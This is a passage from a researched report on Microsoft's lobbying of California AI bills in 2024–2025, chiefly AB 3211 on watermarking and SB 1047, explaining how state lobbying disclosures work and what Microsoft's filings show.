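# Microsoft's California lobbying on AI bills, 2024–2025

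## How California discloses lobbying on bills

In 2024 and 2025, California's Legislature debated several bills to regulate artificial intelligence, and Microsoft lobbied on many of them. State law requires companies that lobby to report their spending every quarter. Anyone can read the reports in Cal-Access, the California Secretary of State's campaign finance and lobbying database. Microsoft's filings show how much the company spent each quarter, which lobbying firms it hired, and which bills its representatives discussed with state officials. They do not show which side it took on a bill, how much it spent on that bill, or which officials its lobbyists met.

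Evidence that Microsoft lobbied on a bill therefore does not show whether it supported or opposed the bill. Its membership in a trade association, a body that lobbies for its member companies, does not show this either, because an association may oppose a bill that one of its members does not mind or even likes.

### Who has to report, and when

California's lobbying rules come from the Political Reform Act, a ballot measure that voters passed in 1974. The Act also created the Fair Political Practices Commission to enforce them. The commission's *Lobbying Manual* (2019) bases its definitions on "direct communication", which means talking or writing to a state official, answering the official's questions, or appearing before the official as a witness. An employee becomes an in-house lobbyist by spending at least a third of their paid time in a calendar month on direct communication to influence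 legislation or regulations. Someone who lobbies for outside clients becomes a contract lobbyist once they earn $2,000 for it in a month.

A company that employs an in-house lobbyist or hires a lobbying firm is a "lobbyist employer" and must report however little it pays. Many people who speak for a large company don't count as lobbyists. An executive who flies to Sacramento for two meetings spends well under the required third of the month on lobbying. An engineer who explains a bill's technical effects to a senator while the company's registered lobbyist is in the room is not engaged in direct communication, under the manual's exception for subject-matter experts.

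An employer that must register has 10 days to do so after qualifying, according to the copy of the statute in Legalfina's *Section § 86100*. Companies that only hire an outside firm need not register, as Public.Law's *Government Code section 86100* shows, but they must still file quarterly reports. A company with neither a lobbyist nor a lobbying firm reports only for quarters in which it spends $5,000 or more to influence the state, for example on newspaper advertisements urging readers to call their legislators.

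Reports are due on April 30, July 31, October 31 and January 31, each covering the quarter that ended a month before. An employer files even for a quarter in which it spent nothing. The state groups the quarters into two-year cycles that match the legislative session, which begins in odd-numbered years, so 2024 ended one cycle and 2025 began the next. The cumulative totals in the main report generally run from the start of the session, so those in a 2024 report normally include 2023.

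A worse defect in the calendar is that the public sees lobbying reports for July to September only after the bills have been decided. That quarter includes the Legislature's last votes and, in even-numbered years, the whole period in which the governor signs or vetoes bills. Lobbyists and their clients spent more than $100 million in that quarter in both 2019 and 2020, according to a statement by Senator Ben Allen in the Assembly Committee on Elections' *SB 459 (Allen)* (2021). The governor decided two of the best-known AI bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, on September 29, 2024 and September 29, 2025, respectively. In both years, the reports for that quarter were not due until October 31.

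### The employer report, part by part

Lobbyist employers file their quarterly reports on Form 635. The chapter on quarterly reports in the Fair Political Practices Commission's manual includes a completed sample form for a fictional "California Care Providers' Association". The total on the form is $116,556.96 for one quarter, made up of four amounts.

The largest amount, $62,021.04, is the pay of the association's two in-house lobbyists. This line includes gross wages, reimbursed expenses and benefits given in place of wages, such as stock options, but not payroll taxes or ordinary health and retirement contributions. If a lobbyist also does other work, the employer reports only the lobbying share of the salary. The employer keeps a written note of its method but works out the share itself, so two companies with identical staff could report different amounts.

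The employer next reports its fees to lobbying firms, which total $9,000 in the manual's example. It must name every firm it has authorized to lobby, including any it paid nothing that quarter. Readers can check these entries against Form 625, on which each lobbying firm lists its clients, the fee from each and the bills it worked on for each. In the example, the association lists five bills and one regulation, while its firm lists three of those bills under the association's name. The association's in-house staff presumably handled the other items. Because the employer and the firm both report the $9,000, adding their reports together counts it twice.

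"Activity expenses" are payments that benefit officials or their immediate families. The specimen lists $12,616.80 of them, ranging from a senator's $23.19 breakfast to the salary of an official's spouse. The employer must name the official, the payee and the amount. The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying Rules* cap gifts at $10 a month from a lobbyist or lobbying firm, and at $630 a year from any single source in 2025 and 2026. This part of the form names officials only when a payment benefited them or their immediate families, so it does not record meetings that involved no such payment.

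The fourth sum, "other payments to influence", is a catch-all for lobbying costs that do not belong on the first three lines. The regulation behind the form, the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Reports by Lobbyist Employers and Persons Spending $5,000 or More*, puts several kinds of cost here:

- a share of the pay of employees who are not lobbyists but spend at least 10% of their paid time in a month on lobbying or on supporting it
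- advertising and campaigns that urge other people to contact officials
- polling, research, consultants and events
- lobbyists' expenses that the employer pays directly to a restaurant, hotel or card company
- office overhead that the company would not have had without its lobbying

An attachment, Form 640, breaks this sum down. A private employer must name each payee that received $2,500 or more in the quarter and give each payment a one-letter code for its main purpose, so the code may not show everything the payment was for. The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying* (2016), a fact sheet on these payments, gives the example of a company that pays a firm $100,000 for commercials, though $10,000 of it is for strategy advice, and codes the whole amount as advertising.

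The first page of the report lists bills and regulations. An employer must list a bill if an employee or a hired firm communicated directly with an official to influence it during the quarter, or had instructions to. For a regulation, the employer also names the agency. It must leave out bills that died before the quarter began and bills it was only monitoring. A bill's presence in a report is therefore decent evidence that the company lobbied on it directly, or at least told its lobbyists to. If the bill is missing, the company probably did not lobby on it directly that quarter, though its trade association may have. The state also counts the governor's signature or veto as legislative action, so a company that pressed only for a veto lists the bill in the same way as one that negotiated amendments with legislators.

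Form 635 ends with campaign contributions. A responsible officer, or an attorney or accountant acting for the company, signs it under penalty of perjury.

### What the report leaves out

The form does not require an employer to state whether it supported or opposed a bill. The California Clean Money Campaign, an advocacy group, called the result "a needless guessing game" in a letter quoted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 459* (2022). Senator Allen tried to end the guessing with SB 459. As it stood in June 2021, the bill would have required lobbying firms and their clients to give their position on each bill they lobbied, in terms such as "support", "neutral" or "oppose unless amended" (opposed unless the bill's author makes stated changes).

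The Legislature passed a much narrower bill in August 2022. The final text requires filers to report a position only for advertisements about a bill for which they paid someone $2,500 or more, according to the Franchise Tax Board's *Bill Analysis*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, according to Common Cause's *Newsom Signs Bill Shining Light on Statewide Lobbying Activity* (2022).

Even that rule did not apply to lobbying in 2024 and 2025. It takes effect one year after the Secretary of State certifies a replacement for Cal-Access, and the replacement is years late. Lathan (2026), in *California's outdated campaign website still isn't fixed after 10 years*, reported that the Secretary of State's office had just delayed the launch from November 16, 2026 to February 16, 2027. If certification comes with the launch, the rule starts in February 2028. The office plans to move the older filings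 to the new system.

Employers do not have to divide their spending between bills either. The example association's $116,556.96 covers five bills and a regulation, with no basis for dividing it among the six. The reporting regulation allows filers to separate what they spent on legislation from what they spent on regulations, but does not require it. This is a serious problem for a company with Microsoft's range of interests, because a quarter's total can mix AI bills with any other state business on the list.

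The third gap is that California does not require anyone to disclose which offices or staff members a lobbyist met, or which lobbyist worked on which bill. CalMatters (2025), a nonprofit newsroom that covers state government, noted this in its analysis of the 2024 filings.

The figures that employers do report also warrant some caution. Companies can correct a report at any time by filing an amendment form. The Franchise Tax Board, which audits lobbying reports, wrote in its analysis of SB 459 that it lacked the staff for its existing lobbyist audits. This suggests that few people check the reports, but not that any particular filing is wrong.

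### Money that passes through associations

The same lobbying money can be reported twice. In 2024, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, reported spending nearly $7.4 million on California lobbying, $7 million of which came from Google. Google had to report the $7 million when it paid the association for advocacy, and the association had to report it again when it spent the money. Adding the two filings together therefore overstates the total by $7 million.

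CalMatters could not remove such repeats from its statewide figure of about $540 million for 2024, because the data do not separate payments to other lobbyist employers from payments to recipients such as media consultants. For a single company, a reader can find repeats more easily by looking up whether each payee named on its Form 640 also files as a lobbyist employer.

The regulation exempts ordinary dues to a genuine trade association, even when the association spends part of them on lobbying, so a private company's report does not include them. State and local agencies do have to itemize their dues above a threshold. The association's report does not show what each company paid either. A "lobbying coalition", a group of ten or more that forms mainly to lobby and shares the cost, must list each member's payments. But an established trade association that provides other services to its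 members does not count as a coalition, so it files as an ordinary lobbyist employer without that list. A company can therefore help fund a campaign against a bill through its dues without reporting the payment or the bill.

### Where positions are recorded

Positions on bills are public, but they appear in the Legislature's documents instead of the lobbying reports. A company or association that wants its position on record usually writes to the committee about to hear the bill, and it can also send a representative to testify. Committee staff then write an analysis for the members, which typically ends with a list of supporters and opponents and sometimes quotes their letters. A typical example, the Senate's floor analysis of SB 459, lists eight supporters and two opponents, notes that staff verified the list on August 31, 2022, and quotes one letter from each side.

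The dates of these lists matter because legislators amend bills repeatedly, and a group that opposed the April version may have become neutral by August. The lists name only those who wrote in, so when a trade association sends a letter in its own name, its members are not added.

CalMatters runs Digital Democracy, a free database that gathers these positions and lets readers look them up by bill or by organization. Its records show that organizations that spend more on lobbying don't always take more public positions. The utility PacifiCorp reported more than $13.4 million in California lobbying in 2024, during a campaign for a rate increase, but took no public position on any bill that year. Pacific Gas & Electric spent nearly $3.6 million in the same year and took positions on 45 bills over the two-year session. CalMatters also uses the database to calculate how often organizations "got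 their way", counting a win when a bill the group opposed failed or a bill it supported passed the Legislature. This measures how often a group's position matched the outcome, but not whether the group influenced it, since a letter opposing a bill that was already going to fail also counts as a win.

Three AI bills bear most directly on Microsoft's record:

- AB 3211 (2024) would have required provenance data, which record where a file came from and whether AI made or altered it, in AI-generated media; it passed the Assembly but died without a Senate floor vote when the session ended on August 31, 2024.
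- SB 1047 (2024) would have made developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, take precautions against catastrophic harm; Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.
- SB 53 (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents; Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

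## What Microsoft's quarterly reports show

Microsoft should have filed eight quarterly lobbying reports in Cal-Access for 2024 and 2025. A public copy was found of only one report's bill list, for July to September 2024. California Target Book's *SB 892*, a page in an online guide to California politics, reproduces the list under filing number 2974221. The copy omits Microsoft's total lobbying spending, the name of its lobbying firm and the firm's fee, so these details are missing for all eight quarters.

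Hearing records supply a little of the missing information. Testifying before a committee counts as direct communication, so an employer should list any bill on which its lobbyist testified. CalMatters Digital Democracy's *Microsoft Corporation* lists five such appearances in 2024 and 2025. A dash in the table means that no copy of the entry was found, not that Microsoft reported nothing.

| Quarter | Total reported | Lobbying firm and fee | AI bills listed | Filing number | Bills on which a lobbyist testified for Microsoft |
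|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2024 | – | – | – | – | None recorded |
| Apr–Jun 2024 | – | – | – | – | AB 2097 (twice), AB 1831 |
| Jul–Sep 2024 | – | – | AB 1831, AB 2013, AB 2355, AB 2930, AB 3211, SB 892, SB 942, SB 1047 | 2974221 | None recorded |
| Oct–Dec 2024 | – | – | – | – | None recorded |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | – | – | – | – | AB 887 |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | – | – | – | – | SB 540 |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | – | – | – | – | None recorded |
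| Oct–Dec 2025 | – | – | – | – | None recorded |

AB 1831 is the only bill in the last column that is about AI. A lobbyist spoke about it on Microsoft's behalf in a Public Safety committee on June 18, 2024, so the company's report for that spring should include the bill. The other testimony was about computer science classes (AB 2097 and AB 887) and the electricity grid (SB 540).

Target Book's page of reports that mention SB 892 lists Microsoft only for July to September 2024. Microsoft may have lobbied on the bill only in that quarter, but the page is weak evidence of that. Amazon's lobbying firm reported working on SB 892 in both the spring and summer quarters, yet the page lists neither of Amazon's own reports for those quarters. Either the page is missing some reports or some employers leave out bills that their firms handled.

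### The report for July–September 2024

Microsoft listed 15 bills that quarter, and eight of them were about AI:

- AB 1831 extended California's laws on child sexual abuse material to images made with AI. Newsom signed it.
- AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Newsom signed it.
- AB 2355 requires political committees to label advertisements made or substantially altered with AI. Newsom signed it.
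- AB 2930 would have placed duties on the developers and users of automated decision tools, and given consumers certain rights. Mahoney (2024), in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, noted that the users it covered could include nonprofits and government agencies as well as businesses. The bill died in the Legislature.
- AB 3211 would have required AI companies to put hard-to-remove watermarks carrying provenance data into generated content. It also set requirements for large online platforms, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 3211 (Wicks)* (2024).
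- SB 892 would have set standards for the automated decision systems that the state buys. No legislator voted against it in any of its three floor votes, but Newsom vetoed it on September 20.
- SB 942 requires large providers of generative AI to offer a free tool for detecting content that their systems made. Newsom signed it.
- SB 1047, the frontier-model bill that Newsom vetoed, was the most controversial AI bill to pass that year, in the view of the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024).

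An early version of SB 1047, from March 2024, required safeguards both from developers of powerful models and from companies that supplied the computing power to train them, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Both requirements would have affected Microsoft, which builds its own models and rents out computing power through its cloud service, Azure.

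The other seven bills covered a wide range of business:

- payments to news publishers (AB 886)
- website accessibility (AB 1757)
- computer science in schools (AB 2097)
- the reliability of the electricity supply (AB 2368)
- subscriptions that renew automatically (AB 2863)
- taxes tied to the state budget (SB 167)
- backup power plants at data centers (SB 1298)

Microsoft also reported lobbying on the budget itself and on the Integrated Energy Policy Report, a planning document that the California Energy Commission produces.

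A lobbying firm's fee would not show how much of this work concerned AI, because firms often charge a flat rate. The information company Thomson Reuters, for example, paid its firm $8,000 in each of the first three quarters of 2024, while the number of bills the firm listed for it went from 20 to 23 to 19.

Microsoft's list was broader than IBM's and narrower than Meta's. IBM reported four bills for the same quarter, all of which were also on Microsoft's list. Meta's report for the previous quarter had 34, including all eight of Microsoft's AI bills. Meta also listed AB 2655 and AB 2839, which dealt with deceptive election content, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association listed both for July to September. Microsoft listed neither, so it probably did not lobby on them directly in the months when the Legislature and governor were deciding on them.

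### Whether Microsoft lobbied the governor on SB 1047

Microsoft's entry lists the bill numbers without naming an office, then continues "Legislature and Governor re: Budget". Taken alone, this might suggest that the company approached the governor's office only about the budget. IBM's lobbying firm, Kahn, Soares & Conway, specified which offices it lobbied on each bill. For the same quarter, in which IBM paid it $28,000, the firm reported lobbying the Legislature on SB 892, AB 2930 and SB 1047, and the Office of the Governor on SB 1047.

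But IBM's own report for that quarter lists SB 1047 without mentioning the governor. An employer can evidently pay a firm to lobby the governor on a bill and leave the governor out of its own entry. Microsoft's entry comes from the same kind of report, so it does not rule out that Microsoft, or a firm working for it, lobbied the governor on SB 1047. If Microsoft used a firm, that firm's report would be the better place to check.

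A mention of the governor also doesn't necessarily show that a firm lobbied his office. For January to March 2024, the lobbying firm Fernandez Jensen Kimmelshue listed two dozen bills for Meta, including SB 1047, under the heading "California State Legislature and Office of the Governor." The Senate Judiciary Committee did not hear SB 1047 until April 2. The firm used the same heading for another client, the Technology Industry Association of California, in the next two quarters, so it looks more like the firm's standard wording than a record of whom its lobbyists met.

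Other organizations have also filled in this part of the form loosely. Amazon's report for October to December 2024, also reproduced by California Target Book, lists SB 1047 under both the governor's office and the Legislature, although Newsom had vetoed the bill before the quarter began. TechEquity Collaborative, a group that lobbied on many of the same bills, reported the same list of more than 40 measures for July to September 2024 and for January to March 2025, although the legislative session for those bills had ended by January 2025. The software company Workday listed AB 2930 and AB 3211 as Senate bills.

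The report shows that Microsoft lobbied on SB 1047 that quarter or had instructed its lobbyists to. The company also reported lobbying the governor on the budget. Six of the eight AI bills in the report reached Newsom's desk before the quarter ended, so Microsoft had reason to approach his office about more than the budget. The entry does not show whether it did or what it asked for.

### SB 53 and the 2025 reports

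None of Microsoft's bill lists for 2025 were found, so it is unknown in which quarters, if any, the company listed SB 53 or any other AI bill that year. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, so the three reports for January to September matter most.

Anyone searching the filings for SB 53 has to check the dates. Lobbying reports identify bills only by number, and the Legislature reuses numbers in each two-year session, as Target Book warns on its bill pages. An "SB 53" in a 2024 report normally means a different bill from the 2025 AI bill.

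Digital Democracy's record of positions is a poor substitute for the missing lists. For 2025, it includes Microsoft's support for five bills, including AB 410 on bot disclosure, but no position on SB 53. The lack of a recorded position does not mean that Microsoft stayed out of the debate.

### Other companies' spending

The figures for other AI companies come mainly from CalMatters' analyses of state filings. They cover all of a company's state lobbying, not just its work on AI bills.

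CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) gives figures for 2025 and some for 2024. The partial figures for Google and Meta come from CalMatters (2024), which covers the third quarter of 2024.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Not found | Not found |
| Google | About $11.2 million from January to September | More than $3.5 million |
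| Meta | Nearly $366,000 from July to September; full year not found | At least $4.6 million |
| OpenAI | Nearly $140,000 | More than $155,000 |
| Anthropic | None reported | More than $200,000 |

Google's 2024 figure is the sum of $10.7 million for the third quarter and an average of about $261,000 for each of the first two. CalMatters later gave $10 million for the year, which must be a rounded or partial sum. Meta's 2024 total was well below its $4.6 million for 2025, since CalMatters found that 2025 was by far Meta's highest year of spending since it began lobbying the state in 2010.

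Some much larger figures reported for 2025 cover more than lobbying. CalMatters put Meta's spending on California politics that year at nearly $30 million, but more than $25 million of it went to political committees. CalMatters' $39 million figure for the technology industry also includes cryptocurrency companies, campaign contributions, and company donations to nonprofits at officials' request.

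OpenAI and Anthropic spent little by comparison. OpenAI first lobbied California officials in 2024, and Anthropic first reported such spending in 2025. Meta's total that year was roughly 30 times OpenAI's. Microsoft's place in this range is unknown without its totals.

### Google's third quarter of 2024

Google's $10.7 million shows that total spending can be a misleading measure of lobbying on AI. It was the largest amount any organization had reported for a single quarter in a decade, according to CalMatters (2024), and nearly 90 times what Google had spent in the same quarter of 2023. The surge could be mistaken for a campaign against SB 1047 because the bill's final votes and veto came in the same quarter.

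Most of Google's spending went toward opposing two bills that would have made large technology platforms help pay for news. About 91% of its total went to two associations: the California Taxpayers Association received $2.75 million, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association received $7 million. The two groups spent $9.7 million on media consulting and ran television and social media advertisements against the bills.

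AB 886 would have made companies such as Google pay a fee or negotiate with news outlets for using the outlets' work. A second bill, from Senator Steve Glazer, would have charged large platforms a fee that he estimated would raise $500 million a year for news outlets. Both bills died after Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, the author of AB 886, announced a deal in August in which Google agreed to provide $55 million over five years for local newsrooms and $70 million for an AI accelerator. Glazer, who did not support the deal, described Google's lobbying as "a reflection of the cheaper alternative".

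Without the two association payments, Google's total falls to about $950,000. Amazon reported a little over $918,000 for the same quarter, its own record. Google's $950,000 covered lobbying on more than 30 bills, as well as lobbying of the governor's office and several state agencies. Some of it went toward fighting SB 1047, though the filing does not show how much.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, said that Google was a leading voice against the bill but that its lobbying in the Capitol seemed more focused on journalism. "It was not a tidal wave of activity," he said of the lobbying on SB 1047, and he saw more of the company's effort online and on social media. Wiener had a stake in the fight and may not have known of every meeting, but his account fits the payments in Google's report. CalMatters' later description of the $10 million as money spent to defeat both AI regulations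 and the journalism bill therefore overstates AI's role.

Microsoft's report for the same quarter also lists AB 886. If Microsoft's total for that quarter is high, readers would need to make the same check for payments to associations before treating it as spending on AI bills.

### Federal lobbying and campaign contributions

Microsoft also lobbies Congress and federal agencies, but companies report federal lobbying under a different law, so federal totals can't replace Microsoft's missing state figure. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) ranked Microsoft, Meta and Google highest in federal spending on AI lobbying in 2025. That ranking excludes their spending in Sacramento.

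Campaign contributions are also separate from lobbying spending. Microsoft's political action committee, a fund that collects voluntary donations and passes them on to candidates, gave $27,500 to eight California legislators in 2024, according to Digital Democracy's records. That sum includes two $1,500 entries for Assemblymember Blanca Rubio on the same day, one of which may be a duplicate. In 2025 the committee gave $22,400 to seven legislators, with the last recorded gift on July 7. The largest, $5,900, went to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas.

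The recipients included Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 2930 and received $3,000 in February 2024. Wicks, who wrote AB 3211 as well as AB 886, received $2,500 in each year. Her first gift came three weeks after both bills had died. The records list no gifts to Newsom in either year; the committee had last given to him in October 2023, a gift of $20,000.

These are small sums in California politics. For comparison, Google gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor on a single day in September 2024. The records don't link any of Microsoft's gifts to a particular bill.

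## AB 3211 and other AI bills on which Microsoft spoke for itself

Microsoft's report for July to September 2024 lists eight AI bills without showing which side the company took. Journalists saw a letter in which Microsoft supported one of them, AB 3211.

Assemblymember Buffy Wicks introduced AB 3211 in February 2024. Its sponsor was the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, a project of the advocacy group California Common Cause. *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), which staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for the first hearing in April, describes a plan in three steps. AI developers would mark their systems' output as fake, cameras would mark their recordings as real, and online platforms would show those marks to viewers.

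### Provenance data, watermarks and labels

Provenance data is information about a picture's origin, and a developer can attach it in several ways. Metadata is descriptive information stored in the file alongside the picture, and a cryptographic signature can show who vouches for it. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the picture itself, such as a slight correlation between the brightness of certain pixels. A digital fingerprint is a value that identifies the picture so that software can look up its history in a database. A label is a notice that the platform shows viewers after reading the hidden data.

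Suppose someone used an AI image generator to make a realistic picture of ballots burning outside a polling place. Under the bill's final text, the California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024), the generator's developer would have had to attach provenance data that was difficult to remove and that, at a minimum, identified the picture as synthetic and named the developer. If the user posted the picture on a large social network, the network would have had to label it with any provenance data its software detected, and other users could have tapped the label to read the details. Anyone who found the picture elsewhere could have checked it with a detection tool the developer would have had to provide.

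The system works less well if the user posts a screenshot of the picture. Understanding AI's *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill* pointed out that the new file has none of the original metadata. A watermark might survive, but the Assembly committee's staff warned that common screenshot tools and file compression can strip watermarks too. If the network found nothing, it would have had to label the picture as having "unknown provenance".

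A genuine photograph with no provenance data would have received the same label, and most photographs would have lacked that data, at least at first. In an analysis reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025), Assembly staff wrote that no smartphone on the market could yet embed such data in what it recorded.

The platform rules covered social media, video-sharing, messaging, advertising and search services with at least two million monthly users in California. Makers of new cameras and phones would have had to let users attach provenance data. The bill set a starting date of July 1, 2026.

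### BSA's objections and the amendments

In April 2024, BSA (the Software Alliance), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe, wrote to the Assembly committee about AB 3211. According to Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI, Microsoft, and Adobe Back California's AI Watermarking Bill*, BSA objected to the range of content that needed watermarks, the duty to provide tools for checking them, and a reporting system it considered "unworkable". At that stage, the bill would have given developers 24 hours to tell the state about any flaw they discovered, and would have required them to warn other developers and affected users. But BSA accepted watermarks as one part of transparency, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pledges support for AI watermarking rules*.

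The committee's own list of opponents includes the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, and the technology associations NetChoice and TechNet, but not BSA. BSA may have raised concerns without formally opposing the bill, or its letter may have missed the deadline for the list.

Wicks amended the bill repeatedly. In April she dropped a provision that would have effectively banned open-source AI systems, whose code anyone can download and alter. In June she extended the 24-hour deadline to 96 hours and cut the maximum penalty, which had been the greater of $1 million and 5% of a company's annual global revenue. Assembly staff had calculated that a single violation could have cost Meta $6.7 billion.

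The largest changes to AB 3211 came on August 22, nine days before the session ended. Senate staff wrote that these changes "substantially narrow and restructure the bill", according to the analyses in CalMatters' *AB 3211* (2024). Wicks cut the penalties again the next day.

| Subject | Version of June 24 | Final version, August 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI content | An invisible watermark, as hard to remove as possible | Provenance data that is difficult to remove, in a watermark, metadata or a fingerprint |
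| Text | Platforms detect and label deceptive text | Not mentioned |
| Flaws in the marking | Developers tell the state within 96 hours and warn other developers | No such deadline; developers send the state their test results within 90 days |
| AI content with no marks | Platforms try to detect it | Platforms label it as having unknown provenance |
| Chatbots | Users must acknowledge that they are talking to AI | No requirement |
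| Annual reports | Developers and platforms assess risks, and independent auditors check the reports | Platforms report on their moderation of deceptive content, without an audit |
| Highest penalty per violation | $500,000 | $100,000 |

The August changes met two of BSA's three objections by removing the notification system and excluding text and systems that cannot make realistic material. Developers still had to provide a detection tool, but they could use another company's tool and restrict access to protect its security.

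### The letters of support

News of the letters came out on August 26. Tong reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content*, that OpenAI had written to Wicks in support of the bill. According to Jackson, the news site TechCrunch saw similar letters from Microsoft and Adobe.

Senate records confirm that OpenAI and Adobe supported AB 3211, but not that Microsoft did. Neither OpenAI nor Adobe was on the list of supporters that staff verified on August 15. Both were on the August 25 list, three days after the main amendments, but Microsoft was not. The evidence for Microsoft's support is therefore TechCrunch's account of the letter. That account is probably right, since the Senate list matches what reporters wrote about OpenAI and Adobe. Microsoft may have sent its letter after August 25, or only to Wicks.

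The timing suggests that the amendments won the companies over, and Jackson drew the same conclusion. No evidence was found that Microsoft asked for any particular change, although it reported lobbying on the bill that quarter. The four associations that had opposed the bill in April were still listed as opponents on August 25.

### Why Microsoft may have supported the bill

Microsoft's own reasons are unknown, because no published quotation from its letter was found. Jackson asked the company for comment but quoted no reply.

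OpenAI and Adobe did explain their positions on the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote in a letter that provenance standards could help people "understand the origin of content they find online", and he stressed their importance in an election year. Anne Perkins, a policy director at Adobe, also cited election misinformation and said that her company had given technical advice on the bill. Microsoft may have shared the concern about elections, but that is an inference from the other two companies' statements.

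Another possible reason is Microsoft's part in the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024) lists Adobe, Google and Microsoft among the companies that set it up. The coalition publishes a technical standard, also called C2PA, for attaching signed metadata to a file. AB 3211 did not name the standard. Its June version required a watermark, which C2PA metadata alone would not have provided. The August version accepted metadata and referred to widely adopted industry standards, bringing the bill closer to technology that Microsoft had helped develop.

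Microsoft had also made a voluntary promise to the White House in July 2023 to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images. AB 3211 would have made this a legal duty for Microsoft and its competitors.

Membership in C2PA can't fully explain Microsoft's support, though, because Google was also a member and does not appear among the bill's supporters. In 2025, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association even cited the coalition's unfinished work as an argument against AB 853, a later bill on the same subject.

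The bill may also have appealed to Microsoft because social networks such as Meta's would have had to do much of the labeling. This explanation fits OpenAI and Adobe better, because Microsoft owns LinkedIn and Bing, and the bill covered social networks and search engines with enough users.

### Objections and replies

The industry associations argued that the technology was not ready. They told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that researchers at the University of Maryland had broken every available watermarking method and had put false watermarks on images. The Assembly committee's staff explained that someone could easily make a real photograph look fake by feeding it into an AI system and having the system return the same picture with a watermark. Wicks replied that no system is perfect, but that marking and testing would make deception much harder. In June she also agreed to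 delay the bill's start to July 2026, which gave the technology time to improve.

Text was harder to watermark. The associations said that no program could do it, although Google had announced one in May. Short passages are especially hard because a text watermark depends on the choice of words. Assembly staff gave the example of using the word "banana" ten times as a watermark. Nobody would notice it in a document of tens of thousands of words, but it would overwhelm a passage of 100.

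Someone with access to a detection tool can alter a fake slightly, test it, and repeat until the tool no longer recognizes it. This risk is presumably why the final text let developers limit access.

The associations also warned that people would start to ignore labels if they saw them everywhere, including on art and satire. The amendments did little to prevent this. They limited the developers' duties to systems that can make realistic content, which would have reduced the number of AI labels, but the "unknown provenance" label would still have appeared on a huge number of ordinary pictures.

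Some of the opposition came from outside industry. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, offered in April to support the bill if Wicks amended it, but opposed it by June. The group wanted her to focus on the most troublesome content instead of setting broad requirements for everything.

State officials also worried about the cost of enforcement. The Senate Appropriations Committee estimated it at tens of millions of dollars a year, although the Department of Technology's itemized estimate was only about $3.1 million a year after the first year.

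### How AB 3211 ended, and what became law

The Assembly had passed AB 3211 62 to 0 in May, and three Senate committees had approved it by mid-August. On August 31, the last day of the session, the Senate moved it to the inactive file at Senator Gonzalez's request. That file holds bills the Senate does not plan to vote on for the time being. The bill's history does not include a reason for the move, so it does not show whether the associations' opposition stopped the bill.

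Part of the plan became law anyway in 2024 through SB 942, by Senator Josh Becker. It requires developers whose AI systems have more than one million monthly users to provide a free detection tool, put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems make, and give users the option of a visible one. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

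Wicks returned to the other two steps in 2025 with AB 853. Assembly staff wrote that it "incorporates elements of AB 3211", and Newsom signed it that October. According to Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, it delayed SB 942 from January 1 to August 2, 2026, and set later dates for its own requirements:

- From January 1, 2027, large platforms must detect provenance data that follows widely adopted standards and let users inspect it. They must not knowingly strip it out where they can avoid doing so.
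- Also from January 1, 2027, websites that offer AI systems for download must not knowingly offer ones that omit SB 942's hidden disclosures.
- From January 1, 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and recorders must offer to attach provenance data, as far as this is technically feasible.

AB 853 requires less of platforms than AB 3211 would have. It does not require them to label content that lacks provenance data as having unknown provenance. Amendments on September 5, 2025, also dropped a ban on tools designed mainly to remove hidden disclosures. A later bill, AB 2713, proposed further changes to the platform rules, according to CalMatters.

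Microsoft reported lobbying on SB 942, but no record was found of the company taking a position on it. The Senate's list of supporters and opponents of AB 853, which staff verified on September 8, 2025, does not include Microsoft. CalMatters Digital Democracy also lists no Microsoft position on the bill. Microsoft's known support for provenance rules is therefore limited to the version of AB 3211 that failed.

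### AB 1831 and AB 410

Microsoft also spoke for itself on AB 1831, a bill on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. CalMatters Digital Democracy lists Gareth Elliott as the lobbyist who testified for the company in June 2024, but does not record whether he supported the bill, opposed it or asked for changes.

The record is clearer for AB 410, the 2025 bill on disclosure by bots, which Microsoft supported in its own name, though its reasons are not on record. The bill covered a similar subject to the chatbot rule that Wicks had cut from AB 3211 the year before.

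## SB 1047 and SB 53: Microsoft, its trade associations and the other AI companies

Microsoft backed AB 3211 in its own name but stayed out of the public debate over the two frontier-model bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. In August 2024 it said it had no position on SB 1047, and there is no record of it taking one on SB 53. Its trade association BSA objected to both bills.

### What SB 1047 required

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to prevent "critical harms" from AI, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated in June that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of that computing power, so the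 bill would have applied only to future models.

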